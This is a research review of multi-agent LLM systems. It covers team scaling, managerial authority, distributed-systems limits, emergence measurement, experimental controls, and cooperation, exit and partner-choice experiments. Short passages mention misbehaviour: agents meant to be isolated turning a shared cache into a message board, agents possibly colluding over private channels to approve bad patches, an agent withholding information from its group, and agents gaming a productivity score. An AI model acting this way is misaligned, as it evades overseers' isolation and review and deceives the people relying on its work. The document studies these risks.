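*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents never communicate, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. Centralised agents report to an orchestrator, which assigns work and combines the results. Decentralised agents all debate each other in set rounds until they reach consensus. Hybrid teams have an orchestrator but also allow some messages between peers.

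They ran these five architectures on six benchmarks with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. The prompts, tools and total reasoning budget were the same throughout, and a team had to divide the budget among its members.

The table gives the single agent's average score and the relative change for two kinds of team.

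| Benchmark | One agent | Independent | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

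Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). On PlanCraft, hybrid teams had the smallest loss (−39.1%). Averaged over all benchmarks and team types, performance fell by 0.3%.

The transcripts suggest why finance and planning had such different results. In the finance task, one agent can study regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations, without waiting for each other. To build a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks and crafts the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to the crafting. Only the third was necessary, and the messages used up a budget that the agents needed for planning. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the contrast, because the two benchmarks had almost the same complexity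 score (0.41 and 0.42).

Kim and colleagues also propose a threshold at which a team stops helping, when a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. If this is right, better models will make teams useful for fewer of today's tasks. The evidence is mixed. The rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software and command-line work. But decentralised teams gained on office tasks, where the single agent's success rate was well above 45%, and centralised teams lost heavily on command-line tasks, where it was well below. The statistical interaction behind the threshold was also no longer significant once the analysis accounted for correlation between results from the same benchmark. Such a rule would be hard to establish from only six benchmarks.

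### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues estimated that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised teams. These figures are estimates, from the transcripts, of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not of how much more often the teams gave wrong answers. The ordinary measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, was only about 1.1 to 1.3. The figure of 17.2 is also odd because Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures in independent teams, whose agents do not coordinate. The estimates did not significantly predict performance after they accounted for other factors.

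It is still plausible that checking between agents catches mistakes. When agents work independently, the program copies their mistakes into the final answer. An orchestrator can compare the agents' reports first, and debating peers can challenge each other. Agents forgot relevant facts in 24.1% of cases in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. Checking also introduces errors. Misunderstood messages and conflicting assignments occurred in 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated protocol.

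The agents had to follow whichever of the four team structures they were assigned. Even the "decentralised" agents had to debate, and no PlanCraft agent could propose that the others let it build the wall alone. The study therefore measures what happens when a designer picks a good or bad structure for a task, but it can't show whether the agents would have found a better one.

### Changing one authority link

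Comparisons between whole systems change many things at once. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) tried to change only the Manager's authority to order revisions. Two teams each wrote a business report on each of 43 gaming laptops. Both teams had a Researcher, Analyst, Writer, Critic and Manager, with the same worker prompts, tools and models. In the flat team, the Manager could comment on work but not reject it. In the hierarchical team, the Manager could order a colleague to revise, at most twice per report.

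Five language models graded the reports. The flat teams scored higher on usefulness, 4.72 against 4.62 out of 5, and somewhat higher on clarity. The hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Their reports were the same length as the flat teams' but contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could".

The hedging came from the revisions. Before any revision, the hierarchical Writer's draft was statistically indistinguishable from the flat team's report. When ordered to revise, the Writer typically kept 88% of the text but softened its claims and added qualifications. In the 11 cases where the Manager never used its power, the hierarchical report was no worse than the flat team's.

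The harness only required the Writer to produce another draft, and ignoring an order carried no penalty. The Writer could have returned the old draft, but did so in just one of 34 revisions. The compliance therefore came from the models themselves, which fits their training to follow instructions.

The result needs some caution because the authority link wasn't quite the only difference between the teams. The hierarchical Manager also read all the team's work, while the flat one read only the latest output. The effects are small, and the finding on clarity depends on the choice of judges. Two human raters, who didn't know which team had written which report, preferred the flat version in 21 of 39 choices, close to chance.

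Agachan and colleagues conclude that a manager should be able to demand revisions when it can verify something, but not when it can only give an opinion. Their experiment supports the second half of this rule better than the first. The laptops' specifications were the only thing anybody could check, and they were correct in 85 of 86 reports, so a verifying manager had almost nothing to fix.

### Teams as distributed systems

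Engineers have long studied how to make several computers work on one job. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, argue that much of their theory carries over to LLM agents, which also see only part of the situation, work at the same time, exchange messages and make mistakes. One such result is Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job can run in parallel, s workers can speed it up by at most

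S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With five workers, the limit is about 3.6 for p = 0.9, 1.7 for p = 0.5 and 1.2 for p = 0.2. Adding workers doesn't shorten the part of the job that has to happen in sequence.

Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of one to five agents 20 programming subtasks and varied how many of the subtasks depended on each other. When the experimenters assigned the subtasks in advance, speed-ups followed the predicted order, from largest on highly parallel jobs to very small on serial ones. On the serial jobs, teams used on average 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent but finished only 1.13 times as fast.

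In a second experiment, the agents had to choose their own subtasks while talking to each other.

| Median | Assigned in advance | Chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Wait for the slowest agent | 2.64 s | 1.42 s |

The typical self-assigning team was slower than one agent working alone. Agents edited the same file at once, replaced each other's finished work, and started subtasks before the ones they depended on were complete. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without finishing anything. The one advantage of self-assignment was that a fast agent could take over work that a slow one hadn't reached.

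This is good evidence for assigning tasks when the builder knows how they fit together. The experimenters knew because they had written the dependencies themselves, and the agents in the first experiment benefited from that knowledge. The self-assigning teams also had no clear protocol for claiming work. Something like the lock files in Carlini's compiler project might have prevented many of the collisions while still letting the agents choose their tasks. For many real projects, the fair comparison is between a builder who has to guess the dependencies and agents who can discover them.

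### The case for imposing a structure

Builders have good reasons to fix the interaction even if they don't know the best structure.

The most obvious advantage of a fixed protocol is predictability. A limit of three retries or ten rounds limits how long a run can last. When Mieczkowski and colleagues let agents assign their own work, token use rose with team size but speed did not. A fixed format also keeps information from degrading as agents pass it on. Hong and colleagues compare free conversation to the children's game in which a whispered message changes at each step.

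Structure also makes a system easier to audit. Qian and colleagues note that people can inspect the intermediate solutions in a chain to look for the step that went wrong. In MetaGPT, if the design specifies the right interface and the code uses another, the Engineer agent made the error. In an open conversation, the same mistake might have come from a combination of one agent's ambiguous remark, another's bad advice and a third's failure to object. That makes it hard to tell which prompt or permission the builder should change, or who should be held responsible for the result.

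Some checks should be mandatory. The Safeguard is useful because the Writer can't avoid it. The communication standards mostly don't enforce policies, so builders have to put such checks into their own systems. They can still let the agents decide whom to ask for help.

These advantages depend on whether the builder understood the task. The PlanCraft teams followed their structure correctly, and it made them perform much worse than a single agent.

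## What a designed structure hides about group behaviour

When agents follow a structure that a builder imposed, as the PlanCraft teams did, their behaviour reveals little about how they would have organised themselves. Psychologists who study apes have met the same problem. Chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys can pull in food in pairs, but according to *Ape duos and trios*, a study of cooperation among chimpanzees, both species failed to cooperate in earlier experiments that let them choose their partners. Tomasello (2023), in *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions*, describes an experiment in which chimpanzees could get the same food for themselves and a partner either by acting alone or by working together. They had no preference, while young children overwhelmingly chose to work together. If the experimenters had offered only the joint task, the chimpanzees and the children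 might both have done it, and the experiment would not have revealed this difference.

### From taking part to willingness

Applied to LLM agents, the argument runs as follows:

1. What an agent does depends on its dispositions, meaning the tendencies it brings with it, and on the structure in which it acts.
2. If the structure makes an interaction compulsory, an observer never sees an agent refuse it.
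3. Taking part is therefore no evidence that the agent was willing.
4. For the same reason, a group's success is no evidence that the group would have formed, or would have lasted, without the structure.

Psychologists have long debated whether character or circumstances explain what people do. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) applies this debate to LLM agents. The "person" is what the model learned in training, and the "situation" is its prompt, the other agents and their history together. The paper cites an experiment in which a group of agents developed a collective bias that testing each agent alone would not have predicted, because none was biased individually.

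Developers train most models on similar data and towards similar preferences. Ferrarotti and colleagues argue that groups can still add something, because even identical models can settle on different conventions depending on how they start and which ones interact.

An observer can learn more about an agent's willingness to cooperate when the agent is free to decline. Suppose the observer initially thinks an agent is equally likely to be willing or unwilling. If the harness forces every agent to take part, seeing the agent do so should leave the probability that it is willing at 50%. If the prompt merely orders agents to cooperate, and 99% of willing agents and 95% of unwilling ones obey, seeing the agent take part raises that probability to only 51%. If agents may decline, and 90% of willing agents but only 20% of unwilling ones join, it rises to 82%.

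A refusal is informative when the prompt orders cooperation, because it lowers the probability that the agent is willing to cooperate from 50% to 17%. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were instructed to serve the group, so o3's withholding of information was more revealing than Gemini 2.5 Pro's sharing.

Much of what keeps a group together comes from the harness, which supplies the members, calls them again after every failure and delivers their messages. Three repair agents that fix all forty tests in a pipeline might have split up after the first conflicting change if they could have. Failure can also mislead, since agents that fail in a badly chosen structure might succeed in one they had picked themselves.

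The pipeline hides several kinds of behaviour from an observer. An agent that would have refused a pointless task still returns a document. The harness calls an agent again even if it would have withdrawn because a colleague keeps breaking its work. The patch-writer receives its bug reports from one particular agent, so an observer can't tell whose reports it would have sought out. If the other agents would have come to defer to one agent's plans, they exchange no messages that could show this unplanned leadership.

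A builder may have prevented conflict and collusion on purpose. Agents that take turns cannot fight over a file, and agents without a private channel will find it hard to agree to approve each other's bad patches. These restrictions are good engineering, but good behaviour under them is no evidence that the agents would behave well if they could work on the same file at the same time or talk in private.

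### Three objections

La Malfa and colleagues report that the makers of most agent tools think only results matter, and treat agents as components that solve a task under an orchestrator. This view is right for a pipeline that sorts invoices.

Agents' dispositions start to matter when they act outside the designed structure, which can happen by accident. Abrahamsson and colleagues recount how, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other turned a shared software cache into a message board. Agents from different companies may also meet without a common orchestrator. A builder who wants to save money by removing a reviewer also needs to know how the other agents behave when nobody checks them.

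Another objection is that agents can shirk inside a role, so a compulsory structure still leaves some evidence of willingness. This is correct, so the second premise should be narrowed to the claim that a structure removes evidence only about the decisions it fixes. In the experiment on managers' authority, the Writer had to submit another draft but could have returned the old one unchanged. It almost never did, which is some evidence of compliance.

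Shirking is hard to distinguish from incompetence, though, as Yadav and colleagues' experiment showed. An empty patch could mean that the agent didn't try or that it found nothing to fix.

The third objection is that no setting is free of design. Removing the roles still leaves the prompt, the environment and the model's training. Bădică and colleagues note that an LLM's dependence on prompts makes real autonomy hard to achieve. Design may have affected even the ape experiments that allowed free choice of partner. *Ape duos and trios* suggests that cooperation may have failed in them because the apparatus offered one small source of food, which a single animal could monopolise.

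This objection rules out any claim to have observed how agents behave "naturally", but the argument requires only that experimenters compare structures. They can make one part of the interaction optional, keep everything else the same, and see what changes. They might find that a certain model, with a certain prompt, still shares information when sharing is optional and uses up one of its turns. Such a finding would be limited, but it would be evidence of willingness to share, which a compulsory exchange can't provide. Ferrarotti and colleagues call for benchmarks along these lines, which would separate the effect of the situation from that of the model's training.

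### Emergence from anecdotes

In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa and colleagues object that builders script or orchestrate most cooperation. They are almost as critical of open-ended simulations, in which researchers assign no roles, although these should provide better evidence of group behaviour.

La Malfa and colleagues examined more than 60 papers from 2023 to 2025 that mention emergent behaviour. Only a few defined a clear way to measure it, and most described notable episodes. "Generative Agents", which describes a simulated town with a Valentine's Day party, never formally defines emergence. Project Sid ran a Minecraft society and then reported what seemed interesting. In the slides for their paper, La Malfa and colleagues call this "Emergence as Anecdote, Not Science". An anecdote isn't enough to tell coordination from coincidence, or from what a capable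 model would have done anyway.

La Malfa and colleagues also object that developers train models in isolation to answer users, not to negotiate or compete with each other. Most systems also run agents in a fixed sequence or in parallel batches. Of more than 1,400 papers in the field, they found only 22 that dealt with agents acting on their own schedules. This limits voluntary interaction, because an agent that runs only when the harness calls it cannot decide when to approach another.

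They recommend training models on cooperation and competition, and adopting a definition of emergence that an experiment could prove wrong. They would also distinguish agents that pursue the designer's objective in unexpected ways, such as by gaming a productivity score, from agents that start pursuing a different objective.

One reply is that scientists in other fields also recognise emergence by observation, as when biologists watch flocks and ant colonies or economists watch market crashes. Observation can establish that a pattern occurred, but it is a separate question whether interaction between the agents produced it. That question is harder to answer for language models than for birds, because the models may be reproducing group behaviour described in their training text.

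Ferrarotti and colleagues accept that the problems raised by the critique are real, but say they are asking a different question. They want to know how agents with prior knowledge behave in groups, and they argue that this question remains however developers train the models. The complaint about isolated training is also somewhat weaker now that researchers train LLM teams together, as with Dr. MAS and CoSIR.

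A larger audit supports the complaint about anecdotes. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) assesses 576 simulations from 350 papers against six criteria, and 91.1% failed at least one. The audit and its criteria are meant for simulations used to draw conclusions about human society, not for studies of machine groups as such, but two of the criteria are also relevant here. One is whether the prompt pushes agents towards the reported result, and the other is whether the agents can tell which experiment they are in.

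Six language models acted as judges and found unnecessary steering in 50.6% of the prompts. This figure is approximate because they agreed only moderately with human judges. Given only the instructions, the models correctly identified the experiment in 65.2% of cases, and in about 84% of cases for strategic games and social dilemmas. This is a problem for anyone who uses such games to study agents' dispositions, because a model that recognises a famous dilemma may follow descriptions in its training data of how people act, or should act.

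The auditors also repeated five experiments with changed designs. In one, agents decided whether to believe a false news story, and the original prompt had told them to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share of believers fell from 56% to 33%. Another experiment tested whether groups of three agents settle into balanced patterns of friendship and enmity, as a theory in social psychology predicts. When the agents had to infer who was friends with whom from conversation instead of reading it in the prompt, the share of balanced groups fell from 61% to 34%. Further tests suggested that making the theory harder to recognise contributed most to this drop.

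At least one group pattern persisted under neutral wording. In a simulation of how social networks grow, a few agents ended up with far more friends than the rest, both when the prompt listed everyone's number of friends and when agents had to get to know each other by talking.

### Measuring whether a group is more than its members

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) offers the kind of measurement that La Malfa and colleagues want. It uses mutual information, I(X; Y), the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. In the time-delayed version, X is what the agents do in one round and Y is something that happens in a later one.

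For two agents with current states X₁ and X₂, and a future outcome T, the information divides into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; T) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S

U₁ and U₂ are unique information, which only one of the agents provides. R is redundant information, which either agent would provide. S is synergistic information, which is available only to someone who knows both states.

Suppose each agent guesses "low" or "high" with equal probability, and T also has two possible values. The table shows three extreme cases, with information measured in bits.

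| How the outcome arises | From agent 1 alone | From agent 2 alone | From both | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents always make the same guess, and the outcome matches it | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| The outcome matches agent 1's guess, and agent 2 guesses independently | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique to agent 1 |
| The agents guess independently, and the outcome is whether their guesses differ | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |

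In the last case, one agent's guess alone doesn't help predict the outcome, because the other agent is equally likely to match it or not, but the two guesses together determine the outcome.

Riedl applied this to a guessing game. Ten agents each name a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't exchange messages, see each other's guesses or find out the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

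Agents that all reason in the same way will usually get stuck. If ten agents each guess a whole number and the guesses must add up to 123, a guess of 12 from everyone gives 120, which is too low. If everyone then guesses 13, the total is 130, which is too high. The group can reach 123 only if some agents guess differently from others, for example if three guess 13 and seven guess 12.

Each of the three conditions had 200 groups, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The control prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona condition also gave each agent a name, an occupation and a personality. The third condition kept the personas and added an instruction to think about what the other agents might guess.

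Riedl ran three tests of group structure. The pairwise test measures S for every pair of agents, with both agents' next guesses as the outcome T. The whole-group test uses the group's error V, the amount by which the total misses the target:

S_macro = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

A positive value means the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions do when added up. The third test measures I₃, the information that three agents' current guesses jointly give about the group's next error.

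| | Control | Persona | Persona and reasoning about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Whole-group measure, all groups together | Above zero | Above zero | Above zero |
| I₃ | About zero | About zero | Clearly above zero |
| Stable differences between agents | Fewest | More | Most |

All three conditions had some synergy, but only agents that reasoned about each other behaved in ways that reliably predicted how the group would do next. Riedl concludes that a prompt can turn a collection of agents into an integrated group. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better. This makes sense in the game, where agents need to aim at the same total but differ in how they get there.

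Several findings warrant caution. The three conditions did not differ significantly in how often groups found the target. The pooled result of the whole-group test was highly significant, but only about 3.5% of individual groups were significant at the 5% level, no more than expected by chance. In repetitions with four other models, three had a lower success rate with personas plus the instruction to reason about others than with personas alone.

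Pairwise synergy can also appear between agents that have no effect on each other. Suppose two agents each pick "low" or "high" at random and then repeat their choice. Their current guesses together reveal both next guesses, which is 2 bits, and each guess alone reveals 1 bit. Riedl's main formula for redundancy compares only how much each agent reveals about each outcome, not whether they reveal the same thing. It therefore counts 1 bit as redundant and none as unique, which leaves 1 bit as synergy. Because raw scores mean little without a comparison, Riedl compares them with scores from shuffled data and, as a further check, removes what simulated agents would do if each searched for the number alone. When the guesses were sorted into three categories instead of two, only the condition with reasoning about others passed this stricter check.

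The wording of the prompts also matters. All of them told agents to help their group, and the prompt about reasoning also told each agent to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group", so the agents were partly following instructions when they complemented one another. That instruction is legitimate for Riedl's aim of finding out whether prompts can steer a group. But the agents also had to guess in every round and could not leave. The measure can detect structure in a group, but it cannot show whether the members would have joined it.

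### Controls for a convincing study

To show that the three repair agents organised themselves and did better as a result, an experiment must rule out several less interesting explanations, each with its own control.

1. Independent agents. Several agents may do well simply because there are several of them. The experimenter should run the same number with the same total budget and no interaction, and combine their work by a fixed rule, as Kim and colleagues did in their comparison of 260 configurations. Riedl's simulated agents, which search alone, serve a similar purpose.

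2. No channel. Here the agents keep their tasks, payoffs and shared environment, and lose only the means of communication. It is easy to remove too much. When Abrahamsson and colleagues took away the store for notes in their arithmetic experiment, they also had to cut part of the prompt and every action except submitting an answer. They therefore added a condition in which each agent had a private store that looked exactly like the shared one. With the shared store, both agents with half a calculation had found the answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 in a second version of the experiment. With private stores they never did. Since the agents saw the same interface in both conditions, the sharing itself must have made the difference.

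3. Neutral wording. *The PIMMUR Principles* has a useful rule for this. A sentence is suspect if the experiment could run without it but the reported behaviour would probably disappear. The advice to check the workspace again, in the arithmetic experiment, is one such sentence. Experimenters should also rephrase the prompt without changing its meaning, in case any change of wording has the same effect, and ask the models whether they recognise the experiment.

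4. Mixed models. Copies of one model may make matching choices because they reason alike, without influencing each other at all. Hayler and colleagues found that agents coordinated much less well with unfamiliar models than with copies of themselves. Each of Riedl's groups ran on a single model, so it is unclear whether the results would hold in a mixed group. Personas are only a partial substitute, since they change the prompt and leave the underlying model the same.

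5. An optional channel. Agents should be able to use the channel or ignore it, get everything they need for the task without it, and lose nothing by staying silent. The experimenter can then compare this with a version in which they must use it. Of the five controls, this is the one that bears most directly on willingness.

To find out whether a message affects its reader, the experimenter has to intervene, because counting how often agents use an optional channel is not enough. Abrahamsson and colleagues recorded a read whenever an agent opened an entry that another had written, even when the two had merely chosen the same name for their notes. They intervened by placing a partner's number in the store in advance, and all four models they tested retrieved it. Planting a wrong number would be a further test, because an agent that relies on the store should then give a wrong answer.

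Even with all these controls, a study's results may depend on details of its code. A second researcher on the same team rebuilt the arithmetic experiment from a written protocol, without seeing the original program or its results. The overall pattern was the same, but one model's rate of coordination was 28 percentage points lower. How strictly the program interpreted the agents' replies also changed what the experiment measured, since an agent could appear uncooperative because the program had rejected its message.

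## Freedom to refuse, leave or choose a partner

In most game experiments, an agent can refuse to help but must still play. A player who pays nothing into a common fund still takes a share of it, and still suffers if the group fails. An exit option lets a player give up that share and avoid that risk in return for a fixed "outside payoff". Partner choice also lets a player drop one partner and look for a better one. Game theorists worked out the effects of these freedoms long before anyone could test them on language models. For example, *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries* (Hauert and Szabó, 2003) distinguishes compulsory from voluntary versions of the same games.

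### The option of not playing

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Orbell and Dawes (1993), in *Social-Welfare, Cooperators Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, let players also choose whether to play at all. In their model, this freedom can raise total welfare and help people who intend to cooperate more than those who intend to defect. This happens when cooperators are more willing to play than defectors, because cooperators then meet each other more often.

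In a hypothetical population, half the players always cooperate and half always defect. Two cooperators gain 2 points each, and two defectors lose 2 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 3 and the cooperator loses 3. If everyone has to play, cooperators average −0.5 points per meeting and defectors 0.5.

Either player can now decline a game, in which case both get nothing. If cooperators accept every game but defectors accept only one in five, cooperators average 0.7 points per meeting and defectors 0.26. The population average rises from 0 to 0.48.

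The defectors in this example are wrong to refuse games, since a defector who accepted every game would average 1.3 points. The cooperators' advantage therefore depends on defectors being too pessimistic about their partners. Such pessimism is plausible in people, who often expect others to act as they would. It is less clear for LLM agents, because among copies of one model that expectation may often be correct.

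### A public goods game with an exit

Five players can each put 1 unit into a common fund. The fund triples, and everyone who takes part gets an equal share, whether or not they paid in. A player can also stay out and receive 1. If k of the S participants contribute, each contributor receives 3k/S − 1 and each defector receives 3k/S. When all five take part, the payoffs are:

| Contributors | Each contributor receives | Each defector receives |
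|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | – |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

If all five players contribute, each receives 2, twice the payoff of 1 for leaving. But if one defects while the other four contribute, the defector receives 2.4. Defecting always adds 0.4 to a player's payoff, because a contributed unit returns only 3/5 of a unit to the player who contributed it. If everyone defects, everyone receives 0 and would do better to leave.

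If three of the five players leave, the fund still triples, but each contributed unit now returns 1.5 units to its contributor. If both remaining players contribute, each gains 2, while one who defected would gain 1.5. If the other player defects, contributing yields 0.5 and defecting yields 0. Anyone who takes part therefore does better by contributing. According to EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, a web page with simulations of the game, this happens whenever the group is smaller than the multiplier.

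*Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Cooperation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) proposes that this cycle explains cooperation between strangers. When most players contribute, defectors earn more and others copy them. As defection spreads, payoffs fall below 1 and players start to stay out. The remaining groups are then small, so contributing becomes worthwhile again and contributors multiply. Groups grow as a result, and defectors again earn more. *Phase Transitions and Volunteering in Spatial Public Goods Games* (Szabó and Hauert, 2002) compares the three strategies to rock, scissors and paper, since each one loses to another.

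The cycle needs several assumptions:

- The outside payoff must lie between 0 and 2. If it were lower, nobody would leave a group of defectors, and if it were higher, nobody would join a group of contributors.
- Two players must be able to run the fund as productively as five. This fails for any task that needs a minimum number of people.
- Players must form groups at random, and must tend to copy whoever earns more.

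However, the mechanism doesn't require anyone to know who defected, so it works where punishment and reputation can't. Hauert and colleagues report that contributors and defectors coexist under a wide range of assumptions about population structure and how players adapt. According to EvoLudo, an experiment with human players, published in 2003, confirmed the oscillations.

The exit option keeps the average payoff from falling to 0, as it would in a compulsory game, but over a full cycle players do no better on average than if everyone had stayed out. In the standard equations for such a population, the share of players who follow a strategy grows at a rate equal to that strategy's payoff minus the population's average. The share who stay out returns to its starting value over a full cycle, so its growth rate must average zero. Those players always receive 1, so the population's average payoff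 over the cycle must also be 1.

Exit is more useful when combined with penalties for defectors. *The take it or leave it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas* finds that penalties can then sustain cooperation in a group of n players at 1/n of the cost needed in a compulsory game, or a fifth for a group of five.

The payoffs in the table also suggest that contributors will be the first to leave. With three contributors, each receives 0.8 and would do better outside, while the two defectors each receive 1.8 and would rather stay. *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?* (online since 2014) derives a similar prediction for self-interested people and then tests it. In its experiments, cooperators did not leave more often than defectors. People's decisions to leave evidently depend on more than their own payoff, so it is worth testing whether language models follow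 the theory.

### Leaving and choosing among language models

Very few published experiments give LLM agents a real way to leave or to pick their partners. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) reports one that does, a tournament in which two teams of three agents, all running on the same small open model, played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After any round, either agent could end the match and move on to its next opponent. Each agent had too few rounds in total to play every match to its full length, so leaving a bad partner saved rounds for better ones. However, leaving did not bring a fixed outside payoff, and the agents could not form their own teams.

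The experimenters compared three kinds of tournament. In one, every agent played every other and aimed for the highest personal score. In another, agents played only members of the other team and aimed for the highest group score. In the third, agents played both teammates and rivals and pursued both goals. The table shows how often agents cooperated in each.

| Model | Personal score | Team competition | Both |
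|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

For Qwen3 and Phi-4, the combined tournament produced the most cooperation, mainly because agents cooperated with their teammates. This is not very surprising, because the agents were told in the prompt that their teammates' points counted towards the group's score, which is a milder version of a shared reward.

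The results provide little evidence about the effect of exit itself. Agents could leave in all three tournaments, so there is no tournament without exit for comparison, and Tonini and Galke don't report how often agents left. Exit could also raise the rate of cooperation without making any agent more cooperative. If agents cut short their matches with defectors, a larger share of rounds will be between cooperators. A useful follow-up would be to run the same tournament with exit disabled and count cooperation separately for each pair.

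In *Not Birds of a Feather* (Wang, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), agents could choose a partner but couldn't refuse to have one. A host agent received a task and short descriptions of six candidates, and had to pick exactly one. All of them ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the prompt described the candidates as equally capable, differing only in personality and working style.

The hosts chose a conscientious partner in 69% of 150 trials, an open-minded one in 22% and an anxious one in 9%. They never chose the extraverted, agreeable or balanced candidate. The choice depended heavily on the task, and the hosts chose the open-minded candidate for every creative one. In another 225 trials, the hosts had personalities of their own and chose a candidate like themselves less often than chance would predict. People, by contrast, tend to associate with others who resemble them.

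These preferences look strong, but the prompt gave the hosts no other basis for choosing. The candidates had no say, whereas Smith's bidding protocol matched tasks to computers by mutual selection. The experiment also ended before any partner did any work, so a host could not learn that it had chosen badly and switch. In theories of partner choice, much of the pressure to cooperate comes from the threat of being dropped, which was absent here.

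### Agreements that agents can decline

More research exists on agents that have to play but can make agreements. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six language models in four games where individual and group interests conflict, including a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own points. In single games without agreements, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

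The experimenters then added one of four mechanisms, which are easiest to understand in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two cooperators got 2 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and a lone defector got 3 while its partner got 0.

- Under repetition, the same agents played again with a probability of 0.8 after each round. Defecting gains 1 point immediately. If the partner responds by defecting from then on, it costs 1 point in every later round, and there are four of those on average.
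- Under reputation, agents met a new partner every round and could see what that partner had done in up to three earlier rounds.
- Under mediation, an agent could hand its decision to a program that followed a published rule. A good rule is to cooperate if both agents hand over their decisions, and to defect if only one does. Handing over is then never worse than defecting.
- Under contracts, agents could agree on payments that depended on their actions. If a lone defector has to pay its victim 2 points, it keeps only 1 and the victim gets 2. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other agent does.

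The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which one to use. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows what Tewolde and colleagues calculated would happen if users kept switching to the best-scoring models.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
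| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with partners' partners too | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation between selfish players, although universal defection is also stable. In practice, reputation worked far worse than the others. When agents changed partners every round, they cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one with no record. They also did worse when they knew more about their partners' past. This is discouraging for open systems where agents rarely meet twice, but a better summary of each agent's record might help.

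Mediation and contracts were partly voluntary. An agent could make its own decision instead of delegating it to the mediator, or reject the winning contract, and the weaker models often failed to use the mediator. But an agent that declined still had to play the original game with the same partner, so its fallback was probably mutual defection. It couldn't leave for a fixed payoff. The agents also couldn't choose between kinds of institution, for instance by replacing a reputation system with contracts.

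Contracts and mediators also relied on the harness to enforce them. Repetition needed no enforcement, which makes its result more impressive, but repetition still left about two fifths of the possible gains unrealised in the equal mix of models. More cooperation is not always desirable, since the same mechanisms could help sellers agree on high prices.

### Talk before acting

Agents can also try to influence each other without binding agreements. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tests this with the stag hunt, a game in which four agents each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four choose the stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone chooses the hare, the stag hunters get nothing and each hare hunter gets 3.

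Choosing the hare is much like taking an exit option, because it gives an agent 3 points whatever the others do. Unlike in the optional public goods game, the others can't carry on after an agent leaves, because catching the stag takes all four.

Without communication, no agent in groups of four different models chose to hunt the stag. When each agent first sent the others one word, 96.7% of choices were for the stag. In groups of two pairs of related models, the share was 52.2% without communication and 100% with it. Some agents could evidently predict models from their own family more easily, but the one-word messages removed most of the uncertainty for all agents.

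The words were non-binding, so agents could promise one thing and do another. But talking wasn't optional, because under the prompt's instructions each agent "must broadcast" one word. The experiment shows that the agents could use a channel to coordinate, but not that they would have opened one or answered if another agent had.

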